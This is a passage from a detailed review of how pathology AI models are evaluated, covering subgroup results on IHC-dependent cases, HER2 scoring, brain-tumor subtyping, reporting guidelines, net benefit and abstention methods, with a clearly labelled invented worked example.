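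|---|---|
| Adenocarcinoma in situ or minimally invasive adenocarcinoma | 4 of 107 (4%) |
| Invasive adenocarcinoma | 62 of 151 (41%) |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 18 of 28 (64%) |
| Other or unknown | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| All | 95 of 300 (32%) |

The model seems to have learned that aggressive-looking tumors spread, which is true on average but wrong for many patients. A hospital that treats mostly very early tumors would see few false alarms, but one that treats mostly squamous cell carcinoma could see them in most patients whose cancer hasn't spread.

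### HER2 scoring tools and faint staining

AI tools can also disagree with each other mainly on borderline cases. Precision Medicine Online's *AI Tools Stumped By HER2-Low Breast Cancer Just Like Pathologists, Study Finds* describes a study, led by the nonprofit Friends of Cancer Research, that compared ten models on 1,124 slides from 733 patients with breast cancer. The models scored how much HER2 protein each tumor carried, on a scale of 0, 1+, 2+ and 3+, rather than whether tissue was cancerous.

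| HER2 category | Agreement among the models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
| 1+ | 60% |
| 2+ | 62% |
| 3+ | 88% |
| All | 65% |

Three pathologists agreed with each other 70% of the time, and the models agreed with the pathologists 65% of the time. The models' agreement was 97% for separating 3+ from all other categories and 85.6% for separating 0 from the higher categories.

This pattern is partly due to the scale, because a tumor scored 1+ or 2+ has a neighboring category on each side, so scores can differ by one step in either direction. But 0 and 3+ each have only one neighbor, and agreement was still 24 points lower on 0 than on 3+. Faint staining therefore also seems to make scoring harder.

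The distinction now matters more for treatment. Until 2022, HER2-targeted drugs were only for patients whose tumors scored 3+, or 2+ with a positive gene test. US regulators have since approved Enhertu for patients whose tumors score lower, including some that score 0 but show slight membrane staining.

These percentages measure agreement, not accuracy. The overall figure of 65% is lower than the agreement on strongly positive tumors and slightly higher than the agreement on tumors for which the newer treatment decisions are hardest.

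### Hetairos and neuropathologists

H&E alone often can't settle a diagnosis, especially for brain tumors. Their current classification relies heavily on molecular tests, particularly DNA methylation profiling, which measures chemical marks on a tumor's DNA. *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model* (Jin, Shmatko and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts 102 methylation-based subtypes from H&E slides.

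The Hetairos study compared the model with five board-certified neuropathologists on 210 slides. Each neuropathologist ranked up to three diagnoses from a list of the 102 subtypes. Neither Hetairos nor the neuropathologists received the patient's age or the tumor's location.

| | Hetairos | Neuropathologists' average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 68% | 30% (18% to 36%) |
| Correct subtype among three choices | 84% | 50% (31% to 70%) |

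The difference is large, and the comparison is fair for the narrow question of who can infer more about a tumor's methylation subtype from an H&E slide alone. That question matters in hospitals with little access to other tests, which is one reason Jin and colleagues give for the comparison.

Neuropathologists were 30% accurate in the Hetairos experiment because they didn't have most of their usual evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that Hetairos diagnoses brain tumors better than they do in practice. They normally know the patient's age and where the tumor is, and they follow the H&E slide with IHC and, if necessary, molecular tests. Jin and colleagues estimate that about 30% of cases need advanced molecular testing, which implies that neuropathologists resolve the other 70% without it.

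The choice of cases and labels also favored Hetairos. The researchers picked one to three slides from each subtype, so rare tumors were far more common than in a clinic. Hetairos had been trained on these exact categories, whereas neuropathologists use H&E mainly to narrow the possibilities and choose the next test. Hetairos and the neuropathologists performed about equally well on subtypes with fewer than ten training cases.

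The prospective part of the study is more relevant to difficult cases. Jin and colleagues ran Hetairos on 210 cases that needed molecular testing because histology and IHC had failed to resolve them. This is a stricter criterion for difficulty than whether IHC was ordered. The model's first choice agreed with the final diagnosis in 155 cases (74%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 79%).

That is close to the model's 75% accuracy on the internal validation set and above its 68% accuracy on slides from outside hospitals. So there is no sign that the model did worse on cases that IHC had left unresolved. This may be because neuropathologists struggle with categories that are molecular, while the model has learned to detect faint visual signs of them. However, the new cases came from the hospital that supplied the training slides, so accuracy might be lower at other hospitals.

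Hetairos also predicted the correct subtype for 76 of 96 samples (79%) that had too little tissue for methylation profiling. Jin and colleagues could include only samples with a diagnosis from other molecular findings, so this figure excludes samples that remained unresolved.

### What makes a human comparison fair?

Comparing a model with pathologists on H&E alone is particularly misleading for cases that needed IHC, because a pathologist had already looked at the H&E slide and decided it wasn't enough. Forcing pathologists to answer anyway will produce many errors, as it did when Kludt and colleagues gave five pathologists lung tumors without IHC. A model can be more accurate than pathologists under these conditions and still be less accurate than they would have been a day later with the stain.

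PulmoFoundation's reader trial has a milder form of the problem. Pathologists often use IHC to tell a lung cancer from a metastasis, but those in the trial saw only H&E slides. Their unaided accuracy of 79.7% on that task is probably lower than in routine work, so the 9.6-point gain with AI may not carry over to laboratories where pathologists can order IHC.

Frozen sections are an exception because an H&E-only comparison is close to real conditions. The surgeon needs an answer within about 15 to 20 minutes, and routine IHC takes much longer. But a pathologist can still defer the diagnosis to the paraffin section. A trial that accepts only "benign" or "malignant" removes that option, so some cases that a pathologist would sensibly have deferred are counted as errors.

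In one comparison by Xu and colleagues, the pathologists did have IHC. They used it with H&E from a needle biopsy to predict which receptors the tumor would show after surgery, while BRAVE used only the H&E. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| Marker and hospital | Cases | Pathologists with H&E and IHC | BRAVE with H&E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estrogen receptor, H21 | 180 | 0.804 | 0.792 |
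| Estrogen receptor, H10 | 703 | 0.789 | 0.804 |
| Progesterone receptor, H10 | 622 | 0.754 | 0.767 |
| HER2, H10 | 622 | 0.524 | 0.722 |
| Average | | 0.718 | 0.771 |

BRAVE's higher average comes almost entirely from HER2. Without HER2, the averages are 0.788 for BRAVE and 0.782 for the pathologists. The pathologists' balanced accuracy of 0.524 on HER2 is barely better than guessing, which is very low for a routine test. In the study's later group of patients, HER2 results from the biopsy and the surgery agreed in all 28 cases that had both. The H10 cases, or how the researchers labeled them, may therefore explain much of the gap.

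The choice of threshold may also have helped BRAVE. Its figures are close to the averages of sensitivity and specificity at the threshold that maximized their sum in each cohort. If the researchers used that threshold, they picked the best one for the model after seeing the correct answers, while the pathologists' calls were already final. It would still be impressive for BRAVE to match a biopsy stain without using one, but these data don't establish that it does better.

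## What should a report of subgroup performance contain?

The prostate and breast studies would be more informative if the researchers had reported a few more numbers. Blilie and colleagues gave no confidence intervals and no results for slides that didn't need IHC. The BRAVE researchers compared their difficult cases with a full cohort that included those cases. In Articulate Pro, researchers recorded which cases had IHC but didn't report the AI's accuracy on them separately. Current guidelines for medical AI studies cover some of these omissions, but don't require researchers to consider difficult cases at all.

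### What the guidelines cover

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) best fits studies that compare a model's calls with a reference standard. It has 40 numbered items. Sounderajah and colleagues consulted more than 240 people and added 18 new or modified items to STARD 2015, an older checklist for diagnostic tests of every kind.

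The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for models that estimate the probability of a disease or a future event. Many pathology models fit both descriptions. A third source, the paper by Van Calster and colleagues, gives advice on choosing accuracy measures.

| Topic | STARD-AI | TRIPOD+AI | Van Calster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup results | Any analysis of how accuracy varies, marked as planned or exploratory | Results for "any key subgroups", with sociodemographic groups as the example | Separate calibration plots for subgroups, as one option |
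| Confidence intervals | Yes | Yes, including for key subgroups | Where possible, except for measures of clinical value |
| Indeterminate results | How researchers handled them, for both the model and the reference standard | No item | Outside its scope |
| Case selection | Eligibility, how researchers found the cases, and whether the series was consecutive, random or convenient | Eligibility, setting and the flow of participants | Outside its scope |
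| Diagnostic difficulty | No item | No item | Outside its scope |
| Extra stains such as IHC | No item | No item | Outside its scope |

Two STARD-AI items indirectly address case difficulty. Researchers should report how severe the disease was in patients who had it, and which other conditions the remaining patients had. In a prostate study, a complete report of the second item would include how many benign slides contained mimics of cancer, such as atrophy or adenosis. Severity is a poor substitute for difficulty because a tiny low-grade focus is hard to diagnose, and a high-grade cancer in crushed tissue can be too.

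The wording also lets researchers decide much of what they report. STARD-AI covers error analysis only "if undertaken", so a team that never examined its model's errors has nothing to report. TRIPOD+AI is stricter about subgroups, but researchers decide which ones are "key", and reporting results by age and sex would probably satisfy the item. Of the 170 people who completed the first survey used to develop TRIPOD+AI, only two listed pathology among their fields, compared with 18 who listed radiology.

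A checklist can't make up for missing work either. Collins and colleagues describe their checklist as minimum recommendations for reporting, not as a way to judge a study's quality. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, a copy filled in for an acoustic study, has empty boxes for sample size and error analysis.

### A comparison planned in advance

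Researchers can go beyond the guidelines, as Mulliqi and colleagues did when they planned the testing of their prostate model. They posted the plan online on July 7, 2024, locked the model's design on August 16, and scheduled the final evaluation for 2025. One planned subgroup analysis compares slides for which pathologists needed IHC with slides they could diagnose without it.

The researchers limited this comparison to the three laboratories with records of IHC use. Their plan lists 728 slides with IHC, 3,371 without it and six with no record. The 728 includes the inflated Swiss count described earlier. They also planned a separate analysis that defines difficulty by growth pattern, using about 300 slides of patterns that pathologists usually find hard. Some of these patterns are very rare in the set. For example, only four slides show small cell cancer.

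The plan doesn't specify how to estimate the difference between slides with and without IHC, or how large a difference would matter. Mulliqi and colleagues also didn't calculate a sample size, because they wanted estimates rather than a hypothesis test and the number of slides was already fixed.

Those are fair reasons for not calculating statistical power, but the researchers could still have estimated how precise the comparison would be. With an estimate like the one given earlier for Norway, readers would have known before the test that the slides could reveal a large gap but could not reliably establish a small one.

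### Describing the cases

A report should begin with the rule used to assign cases to the subgroup. For IHC-dependent cases, it should state which stains qualify a case and whether one stained slide puts all of a patient's slides in the subgroup. It should also say who applied the rule and whether they had seen the model's output. Records are often ambiguous, and someone who knows which slides the model got wrong could unintentionally classify unclear cases in a way that improves the model's results.

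Readers also need to know when the researchers chose the rule that defines the subgroup. A team that has already seen the scores could try IHC orders, report wording and tumor size in turn, and publish whichever makes the model look best. Readers can easily check this if the report gives the dates when the team published its plan, locked the model and threshold, and first ran the model on the test slides. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing plans in advance to prevent what they call "performance hacking".

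The report should then give the number of patients, slides, positives and negatives in the subgroup, since the precision of the results depends on all four. The share of all slides that fell into the subgroup also helps, because it roughly indicates how readily the laboratory orders IHC.

A report should describe the reference standard separately for the immunohistochemistry subgroup, because pathologists had the stain when they labeled those cases but usually not when they labeled the rest. Researchers can perform immunohistochemistry on a random sample of the remaining cases to estimate how many labels are wrong even though the pathologist was confident.

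Exclusions can remove the hardest cases before they are counted. Mulliqi and colleagues planned to leave out slides if the pathologist had found the first cut of tissue unsuitable for diagnosis and asked for another. That rule is sensible for building a clean dataset, but a model in a clinic would still have to handle such slides. Slides can also drop out later. The Norwegian IHC group fell from 247 slides in the plan to 234 in the published study, and the French group fell from 116 to 112. A flow diagram shows readers what happened to slides like these.

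Some cases stay unresolved even after IHC, and some models give no answer when a scan is poor or the score is uncertain. A report should include the number of each, and how many of the cases without an answer turned out to be cancer. Otherwise, a model that gives no answer on every hard slide could appear to have perfect accuracy.

### Reporting the results

The most useful result for a laboratory is the full two-by-two table at the locked threshold, from which readers can calculate sensitivity, specificity, both predictive values and F1. Van Calster and colleagues give these measures lower priority, and would allow sensitivity and specificity only in addition to AUROC, calibration and clinical value. Their reason is that a model with worse probabilities can score better on a measure based on one threshold. That is a good argument against using sensitivity or F1 to choose between models.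 But a laboratory that plans to skip IHC on negative calls needs to know how many of those cases were cancer, and the table gives that number.

The threshold should be based on a clinical judgment about how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. Researchers often choose the threshold that maximizes sensitivity plus specificity, but Van Calster and colleagues reject this because it treats the two errors as equally harmful.

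The report should give a confidence interval for the AUROC and name the method used to calculate it. It should also cover calibration, which is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Blilie and colleagues describe a score above 0.01 as a cancer probability of more than 1%, which is correct only if the model is well calibrated on slides like the ones being scored. A model can be well calibrated across all slides but overconfident on the difficult ones.

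A calibration plot for a small subgroup will be very noisy, but researchers can at least add up the model's probabilities to get an expected number of cancers and compare it with the number observed. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumor model, Van Calster and colleagues found 23% more cancers than expected.

The report should compare the subgroup with the remaining cases and give the difference with its confidence interval. It should break down both groups by hospital, since stains, scanners and labels vary between hospitals. Mulliqi and colleagues had one experienced pathologist regrade a sample of slides from most of their laboratories to separate differences in labels from the other differences.

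Last, the report should contain a review of serious errors, with "serious" defined beforehand. Mulliqi and colleagues used the same grade-based definition as the Iraqi study described earlier, and planned for pathologists to re-read the slides with serious errors without seeing the original diagnosis or the model's output. As in the Blilie study, the weakness is that nobody re-reads the correct calls.

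The same plan has a better design for a different task, detecting cribriform growth and invasion around nerves in prostate cancer. The researchers planned to compare how often pathologists had called slides borderline among the model's false positives and among its true negatives. If borderline slides were much more common among the false positives, uncertain labels would be a likely cause of the errors. Reviews of missed cancers need a similar comparison with a random sample of the cancers that the model caught.

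### A worked example

Suppose researchers test a prostate model at two hospitals, using a threshold of 0.05. A positive call means the pathologist should order IHC. All the figures below are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subgroup rule | Slides for which the pathologist ordered p63 or cytokeratin before the final diagnosis. A technician who had not seen the model's scores took the orders from laboratory records. |
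| Dates | Plan published February 3, model and threshold locked March 1, test slides first scored April 10 |
| Cases | 240 slides from 110 patients, or 20% of the 1,200 slides analyzed; 100 cancer and 140 benign |
| Reference standard | Original diagnosis, from H&E and IHC in the subgroup and H&E alone elsewhere. The team stained 100 random benign slides from the second group and found no cancer. |
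| Exclusions and abstentions | 262 slides met the rule. Of these, 14 stayed unresolved after IHC (the model called 9 positive), 3 had unreadable scans, and the model gave no answer on 5, including 2 cancers. |
| Sensitivity | 92% (95% interval 84% to 96%) |
| Specificity | 70% (61% to 78%) |
| AUROC | 0.92 (0.86 to 0.95), from Hanley and McNeil's formula with a logit transformation |
| Calibration | The scores implied about 2 cancers among the 106 negative calls, but there were 8 |
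| Difference from other slides | Sensitivity 6 points lower (1 to 14 lower), specificity 25 points lower (17 to 34 lower) |
| Missed cancers by hospital | Hospital A: 3 of 60 with IHC, 4 of 200 without. Hospital B: 5 of 40 with IHC, 2 of 100 without. |
| Review of errors | Two pathologists re-read the 8 missed cancers, mixed with 32 random cancers that the model had caught. They withdrew the cancer label from 5 of the 8 and 16 of the 32. One of the other missed cancers was high-grade. |

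The intervals count every 1.3 slides as one, as a rough allowance for patients with several slides. A real study should resample whole patients instead. The counts at the locked threshold are:

| | Cancer, with IHC | Benign, with IHC | Cancer, without IHC | Benign, without IHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls positive | 92 | 42 | 294 | 33 |
| Model calls negative | 8 | 98 | 6 | 627 |
| Total | 100 | 140 | 300 | 660 |

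The model's overall sensitivity was 96.5% and its overall specificity was 90.6%. Only the subgroup results show that it misses a larger share of cancers on the slides where pathologists wanted help, although the gap in sensitivity could be as small as 1 point or as large as 14. Hospital B's results look worse than hospital A's, but the two hospitals had only eight missed cancers between them, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

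The error review raises estimated sensitivity only from 92% to about 94%. Dropping the five doubtful misses alone would raise it to 97%, but the pathologists also withdrew the cancer label from half of the caught cancers they re-read. Applying that rate to all 92 caught cancers leaves 46 caught and 3 missed.

The counts also make it possible to calculate net benefit, the measure of clinical value that Van Calster and colleagues recommend. For a threshold *t* and *n* slides, with TP true positives and FP false positives, it is:

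**Net benefit = TP / n − (FP / n) × t / (1 − t)**

At a threshold of 0.05, one missed cancer counts as much as 19 unnecessary stains, because 0.05/0.95 is 1/19. In the IHC-dependent group, the model's net benefit is 92/240 − (42/240)/19, or 0.374. Staining all 240 slides would find all 100 cancers but include 140 unnecessary stains, for a net benefit of 0.386. The hospitals would therefore do better to keep staining every slide in this group. The model would avoid 98 unnecessary stains but miss eight cancers, which is about 12 stains avoided per missed cancer, fewer than the 19 needed to offset each one.

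The model was poorly calibrated in this group. A hospital that uses a threshold of 0.05 accepts up to a 5% chance of cancer on a slide it leaves unstained, but 7.5% of the slides the model called negative contained cancer. An AUROC of 0.92 would not have shown this because AUROC does not measure calibration.

### How often studies fall short

The review by McGenity and colleagues is a useful baseline because they searched for studies in June 2022, before either guideline was available. Of the 100 studies they found, only 48 provided data usable in a meta-analysis. The review team rated the risk of bias as high or unclear in 42 of those 48 (88%) for how researchers chose patients, and in 33 (69%) for how they developed or ran the AI. Common reasons were that researchers had not chosen cases randomly or consecutively, had not tested the model on outside data, or had not made clear that they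 kept training and test slides apart.

An "unclear" risk-of-bias rating often reflects poor reporting rather than a poor study. McGenity and colleagues rated the risk of bias from the reference standard as unclear in 16 of the 48 studies and high in none, because the papers often gave very little detail about how pathologists had reached the diagnosis. Without that detail, a reader can't tell whether IHC contributed to the labels.

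Most test sets were also too small for a useful subgroup analysis. Where the number of slides was available, the median was 113. If 20% of those slides needed IHC, as in the Norwegian laboratory, a typical study would have about 23 such slides, and perhaps ten of them would show cancer.

More recent evidence suggests these problems have continued. The review of 2023 MICCAI conference papers described earlier found that over half gave no measure of uncertainty. *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a plan for testing a prostate model on another group of patients, cites recent systematic reviews that found widespread risk of bias and too little external validation in studies of diagnostic AI.

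The new guidelines may help. *Reporting of Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Pathology Abstracts* (McGenity, Bossuyt and Treanor, 2022) cites evidence that reporting guidelines can make papers more complete, especially when researchers know about them. But STARD-AI is little more than a year old, and many teams publishing in 2026 will have designed their studies before it appeared. Even a paper that follows the guidelines fully could omit results for difficult cases, since neither checklist specifically requires them.

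### Should researchers report very small subgroups?

Some researchers would rather leave small subgroups out of a report. Readers tend to remember a sensitivity of 100% and forget that it came from 15 cancers, and a company can put it in an advertisement. A study with many small subgroups will also produce some alarming results by chance. Reporting only subgroups above a minimum size would prevent both problems.

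A minimum size, however, would often remove the most informative results. Suppose journals required at least 100 cases in the smaller class, the lower end of the older rule that Van Calster and colleagues cite. Of the three laboratories in the Blilie study, only Norway would qualify. The results from France and Switzerland would be left out, although they were the study's only external tests and included its lowest AUROC.

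Small results also become more useful when someone combines them. If ten hospitals each test a model on 20 IHC-dependent cancers and it finds 18 at each, the 95% confidence interval for any one hospital is 70% to 97%. Across all ten hospitals, the model found 180 of 200, and the interval is 85% to 93%, provided that sensitivity is the same everywhere. A later reviewer can do this calculation only if all ten hospitals publish their counts.

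A fixed minimum number of cases would be better than letting each team decide whether to publish a subgroup result. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 90%, and teams that test it on 20 cancers publish the result only if it finds at least 18. About a third of the results would go unpublished, and the average published sensitivity would be about 94%.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the counts for every planned subgroup, however small, but limit how researchers use them. With fewer than about ten cases in the smaller class, an AUROC adds little to the raw counts and can make the results look more precise than they are. Such results belong in a supplementary table with their intervals, not in the abstract, and researchers should not use them to claim that the model works equally well on difficult cases.

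## How should subgroup results shape the decision to use a model?

A laboratory could use the same prostate model to double-check its pathologists, sort the day's cases, advise on IHC, or sign out benign biopsies without a pathologist's review. If the model finds 92% of the cancers on IHC-dependent slides, the 8% it misses may do little harm when it is double-checking pathologists, who can still catch those cancers themselves, but a great deal of harm when no pathologist reads the slides.

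### The role decides which cases matter

| Role | If the model misses a cancer | Cases that matter most | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | The pathologist's own diagnosis stands | Cancers that pathologists confidently called benign | Results on reported cases, with a review of disagreements and a sample of agreements |
| Prioritizing the worklist | The pathologist reads the case later | Cancers in the routine queue | Waiting times for those cancers in live use |
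| Advising on IHC | The pathologist may report the slide as benign without a stain | IHC-dependent slides | Misses at a locked threshold, on slides that all had IHC |
| Rule-out without review | Nobody sees the cancer | Every serious disease, including those absent from training | A very large test with almost no misses |

When software is used as a second reader, its results on IHC-dependent cases are the least informative, because the pathologist already doubted those slides and would have stained them anyway. The software is most useful on slides that nobody doubted. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, Aslam, Phillips and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial product, Ibex Gastric, on 848 cases from three Welsh health boards. Pathologists reported each case without AI, then the software processed the same slides and flagged eight lesions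 that the reports had missed. Seven were patches of intestinal metaplasia, a change that can precede cancer, and one was a cancer that a pathologist had reported as a benign ulcer.

The software also flagged all 40 cancers and other high-grade lesions in the study. However, reviewers re-examined only the cases in which the software's result differed from the report, so they couldn't have found a cancer that both had missed. Some of the paper's authors were Ibex employees.

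Aslam and colleagues also simulated using the software to prioritize cases. Of the 40 malignant cases, 34 were already in the urgent queue, so only the six in the routine queue could have moved up. Routine reports took an average of 15 to 30 working days, compared with a target of 7 to 10 for urgent ones, so those six patients had the most to gain. The software found all six, which is encouraging, but a model that misses up to 39% of such cancers could do the same by luck.

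Prioritizing cases can also affect when IHC happens. Albert (2025), in *Working out AI validation and implementation*, describes a hospital in Galveston, Texas, where software scores prostate slides overnight. Pathologists check slides with medium or high scores before the late-morning cutoff for ordering stains. They read the rest afterward, so a subtle cancer with a low score could wait an extra day for its stain.

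### Ruling out disease when nobody reads the slide

Letting a model rule out disease without a pathologist's review looks safest where serious disease is rare. *Duodenal Biopsy Audit* makes this argument for biopsies of the upper small intestine. Of 6,245 biopsies at a large British hospital, 74% were normal and only 0.64% contained cancer or a precancerous change.

That 0.64% is about 40 biopsies. A program that called every biopsy normal would miss all 40 and still have an NPV of 99.4% for serious disease. The rarity of serious disease limits how many patients a bad model can harm, but it also makes a high NPV easy to achieve. For this role, a laboratory needs to know the share of serious cases that the model would exclude. BRAVE, the breast model, had an NPV of 0.953 in new patients but excluded about 15% of the cancers.

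Rare diseases are another danger because a model trained on common diagnoses may assign them to the closest category it has. In *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this problem for stomach and colon biopsies. At the Charité hospital in Berlin, the ten most common findings made up about 90% of cases, and 56 other conditions made up the rest.

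They trained a network on the common findings, using tissue from other organs, such as the kidney and liver, in place of examples of unusual disease. The network gave each small patch of a new slide an anomaly score, and the slide's score was the average of its highest-scoring 10% of patches. The AUROC for detecting uncommon conditions was 0.950 in the stomach and 0.910 in the colon. On slides from a Munich hospital with a different scanner, it was 0.945 and 0.859.

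These AUROCs look similar for the two organs, but the share of cases that the model could safely clear was very different:

| Share of uncommon conditions caught | Stomach cases cleared | Colon cases cleared | Colon cases cleared, without two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% | 4.2% | 22.3% |
| 99% | 51.9% | 5.0% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 72.9% | 38.2% | 85.2% |

The last column leaves out spirochetosis, a bacterial infection that pathologists usually need a special stain to see, and a harmless brown discoloration of the colon. The network gave both conditions low scores. A few cases that are hard to recognize on H&E can therefore eliminate nearly all the savings, because the threshold has to drop below their lowest score.

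Leaving out the discoloration is easy to defend, but leaving out the infection is reasonable only if the laboratory has another way to find it. *AI in medicine*, LMU Munich's announcement of the study, says that AI could automatically diagnose around a quarter to a third of cases. The colon results come close to that only when both conditions are left out.

Dippel and colleagues also calculated these thresholds from the same cases they used to measure the savings. The study had only 200 slides with uncommon findings, so even if a test on separate cases had missed none of that number, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The network only separates common from uncommon findings, so a laboratory would need a second model to diagnose the common ones.

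### One laboratory's decision

A hypothetical laboratory orders IHC on 1,000 prostate slides a year, 450 of which turn out to contain cancer. It is considering using the model from the Blilie study, at a threshold of 0.01, to help decide which slides need IHC. In that study, using the model this way would have avoided 21% to 44% of stains, or about 210 to 440 a year at this laboratory.

The lower figure is probably too low, because it came from the Swiss laboratory, which had a smaller share of benign slides. At the Swiss specificity of 52%, the model would correctly classify about 290 of this laboratory's 550 benign slides as benign.

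At the prices quoted earlier, avoiding 210 to 440 stains would save €10,500 to €22,000 at €50 per stain, or £2,300 to £4,800 at £11 per stain. The time saved is harder to estimate, because a report can go out early only if the model clears every doubtful slide from that patient. If a man has two such slides, and each has an independent 44% chance of being cleared, he has about a one in five chance of avoiding the wait.

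The model missed none of the 250 cancers in the study, so the upper limit for its miss rate is 1.5%. At that rate, it would miss about seven of the laboratory's 450 cancers each year. This calculation treats every slide as independent. With the earlier allowance for patients who have several slides, the limit is about 2.5%, or 11 missed cancers a year. Both limits assume that the laboratory's slides resemble those in the study.

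### How many cancers must a test include?

If the laboratory wants evidence that the miss rate is below 1%, it can calculate in advance how many cancers to include in the test. If the model misses none, a one-sided 95% limit requires ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) cancers, which rounds up to 299. For the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, 0.025 replaces 0.05 and the number is 368. If the model misses one cancer, the required numbers rise to 473 and 555.

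This laboratory sees 299 IHC-dependent cancers in about eight months. If results from the same patient are as strongly correlated as in the earlier calculation, it would need about 510 such cancers, which would take more than a year to collect.

A good model can easily fail this test. If the true miss rate is 0.4%, the chance of finding no misses among 299 cancers is only 30%. Even at a miss rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. The laboratory should therefore decide beforehand how many misses it will accept, and plan to include enough cancers that the model can miss at least one and still pass. Adding slides after a disappointing result and stopping once the limit falls below 1% would make the model look safer than it is.

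### Weighing missed cancers against stains

Net benefit, from the previous section, puts missed cancers and unnecessary stains on one scale. The laboratory's alternative is to stain every doubtful slide, so the useful quantity is the model's net benefit minus the net benefit of staining everything:

**Gain = (TN / n) × t / (1 − t) − FN / n**

TN is the number of benign slides left unstained, FN is the number of cancers left unstained, and *n* is the total number of slides. The threshold *t* is the probability of cancer at which staining and not staining seem equally reasonable. At a threshold of 1%, one missed cancer counts as much as 99 unnecessary stains.

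The table multiplies the gain by 1,000 to express it in cancers per year for this laboratory. Two misses correspond to the 0.4% miss rate discussed earlier.

| Cancers missed per year | Gain with 210 stains avoided | Gain with 440 stains avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.1 | +4.4 |
| 2 | +0.1 | +2.4 |
| 7 | −4.9 | −2.6 |

With seven missed cancers, the laboratory would do better to keep staining every slide, no matter how many stains the model avoided. The break-even miss rate is about 1% if the model avoids 440 stains and about 0.5% if it avoids 210. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.5% would require testing the model on 598 cancers without a miss.

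The weight of 99 to 1 is a judgment, and another laboratory could reasonably choose 30 to 1. At that weight, seven misses and 440 avoided stains would give a gain of 7.4. The calculation also counts every missed cancer equally. Missing the only high-grade focus in a biopsy could delay treatment, but missing a tiny low-grade focus may change nothing if the man's other cores already show cancer. Pathologists and urologists could set separate weights for these two kinds of miss before anyone looks at the results.

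### When the evidence on a subgroup is weak

A laboratory that can't show a low enough miss rate in a subgroup can exclude it from the model's intended use and still use the model for other cases, provided that staff can recognize the subgroup before they act on the output. In Wales, regulators had approved the Ibex product only for stomach tissue, so pathologists first identified the tissue in each of 982 cases and excluded 134. A prostate laboratory could similarly require pathologists to order IHC for any slide they are unsure about, whatever the model's score. The laboratory would lose the savings on stains but could still use the model to check diagnoses that pathologists are confident about.

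A looser rule keeps IHC available and lets the pathologist decide. It protects patients only if pathologists still order the stain when the model does not recommend it. Lowering the model's score threshold for recommending IHC is safer, but it leads to more stains on benign tissue. The new threshold also needs to be tested on new slides, since BRAVE's threshold looked perfect only on the biopsies used to choose it.

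The laboratory can also run the model silently, with its output hidden until the pathologist has signed the report. Pathologists keep ordering IHC as usual, so doubtful slides still get the best available diagnosis. Aslam and colleagues did this after setting their thresholds on 150 local cases chosen to include many lesions. The laboratory needs a plan for disagreements, because it can't ignore a flag on a slide it has already reported as benign.

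Old cases provide evidence faster, since IHC has already established the diagnosis in most of them. The Galveston hospital tested its prostate software on 318 slides from its archive, and none of the 104 malignant slides got a low score. That result is compatible with a miss rate of up to 2.8%. It is reasonable support for using the software as a "second look", as the hospital does, but not for skipping IHC. The set included small cancers and benign mimics, but a laboratory that wants to skip stains would need to test the software only on slides that had needed them.

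### Abstention and the cases that remain

A model can also decline to answer when it is uncertain and pass the case to a pathologist. This can make the model safer, but it can also raise reported accuracy by removing difficult cases from the calculation. In the example below, the model declines 130 of 1,000 slides and is no better at either kind of case than before.

| | Routine | IHC-dependent | All |
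|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy if the model answers every slide | 98% | 75% | 95.7% |
| Slides answered | 850 (94%) | 20 (20%) | 870 (87%) |
| Accuracy on answered slides | 98% | 75% | 97.5% |

Accuracy rises from 95.7% to 97.5% because IHC-dependent slides fall from 10% of the total to 2%. The model answered 87% of slides overall but only a fifth of those on which pathologists wanted help, so a study should report the answer rate for each subgroup along with the accuracy.

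Researchers often call the answer rate "coverage", but the word has another meaning in conformal prediction, a method for deciding when to abstain. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in TRUECAM, a framework that can be added to many pathology models. The main task was to distinguish lung adenocarcinoma from squamous cell carcinoma.

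Conformal prediction starts with a set of slides whose diagnoses are known. The software records the score the model gave the correct diagnosis on each slide and finds the cutoff that, for example, 95% of those scores would pass. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis whose score passes the cutoff. A list with both cancer types counts as an abstention. Coverage here is the share of patients whose list includes the correct diagnosis, so listing both types counts as a success even though it doesn't help the pathologist choose.

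With a target of 95%, TRUECAM abstained on about 15 patients, and the number misclassified fell from 14 to fewer than 4. The original model's accuracy of 84.3% implies a test set of about 90 patients, so TRUECAM left roughly one in six undecided.

Aiming for fewer errors can leave many patients without a single diagnosis. With a target of 99%, a version of TRUECAM without its filter for ambiguous parts of the slide was wrong for only 1.9% of the patients to whom it gave a single diagnosis. But judging from the published figures, only about 37 of the 90 patients got a correct single diagnosis, so it must have abstained on more than half.

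The 95% target is also an average over all patients. If a tenth of cases need IHC, the list could include the correct diagnosis for 98% of routine cases but only 68% of those needing IHC and still meet the target. Zhang and colleagues compared results by race and sex. A laboratory would need the same comparison for tumors that had needed IHC, especially the poorly differentiated ones that both the model and the pathologists failed on in the Kludt study.

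The guarantee also fails if the new slides differ too much from the known ones. When half the slides came from outside the model's scope, such as lung tissue without cancer, the list included a correct diagnosis only 48% of the time. TRUECAM screens for such slides, but with an older network it rejected 13.1% of the valid slides in order to catch 98% of the out-of-scope ones. Foundation models separated the two kinds of slide better, with AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.993. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested how pathologists handle the cases that TRUECAM passes to them.

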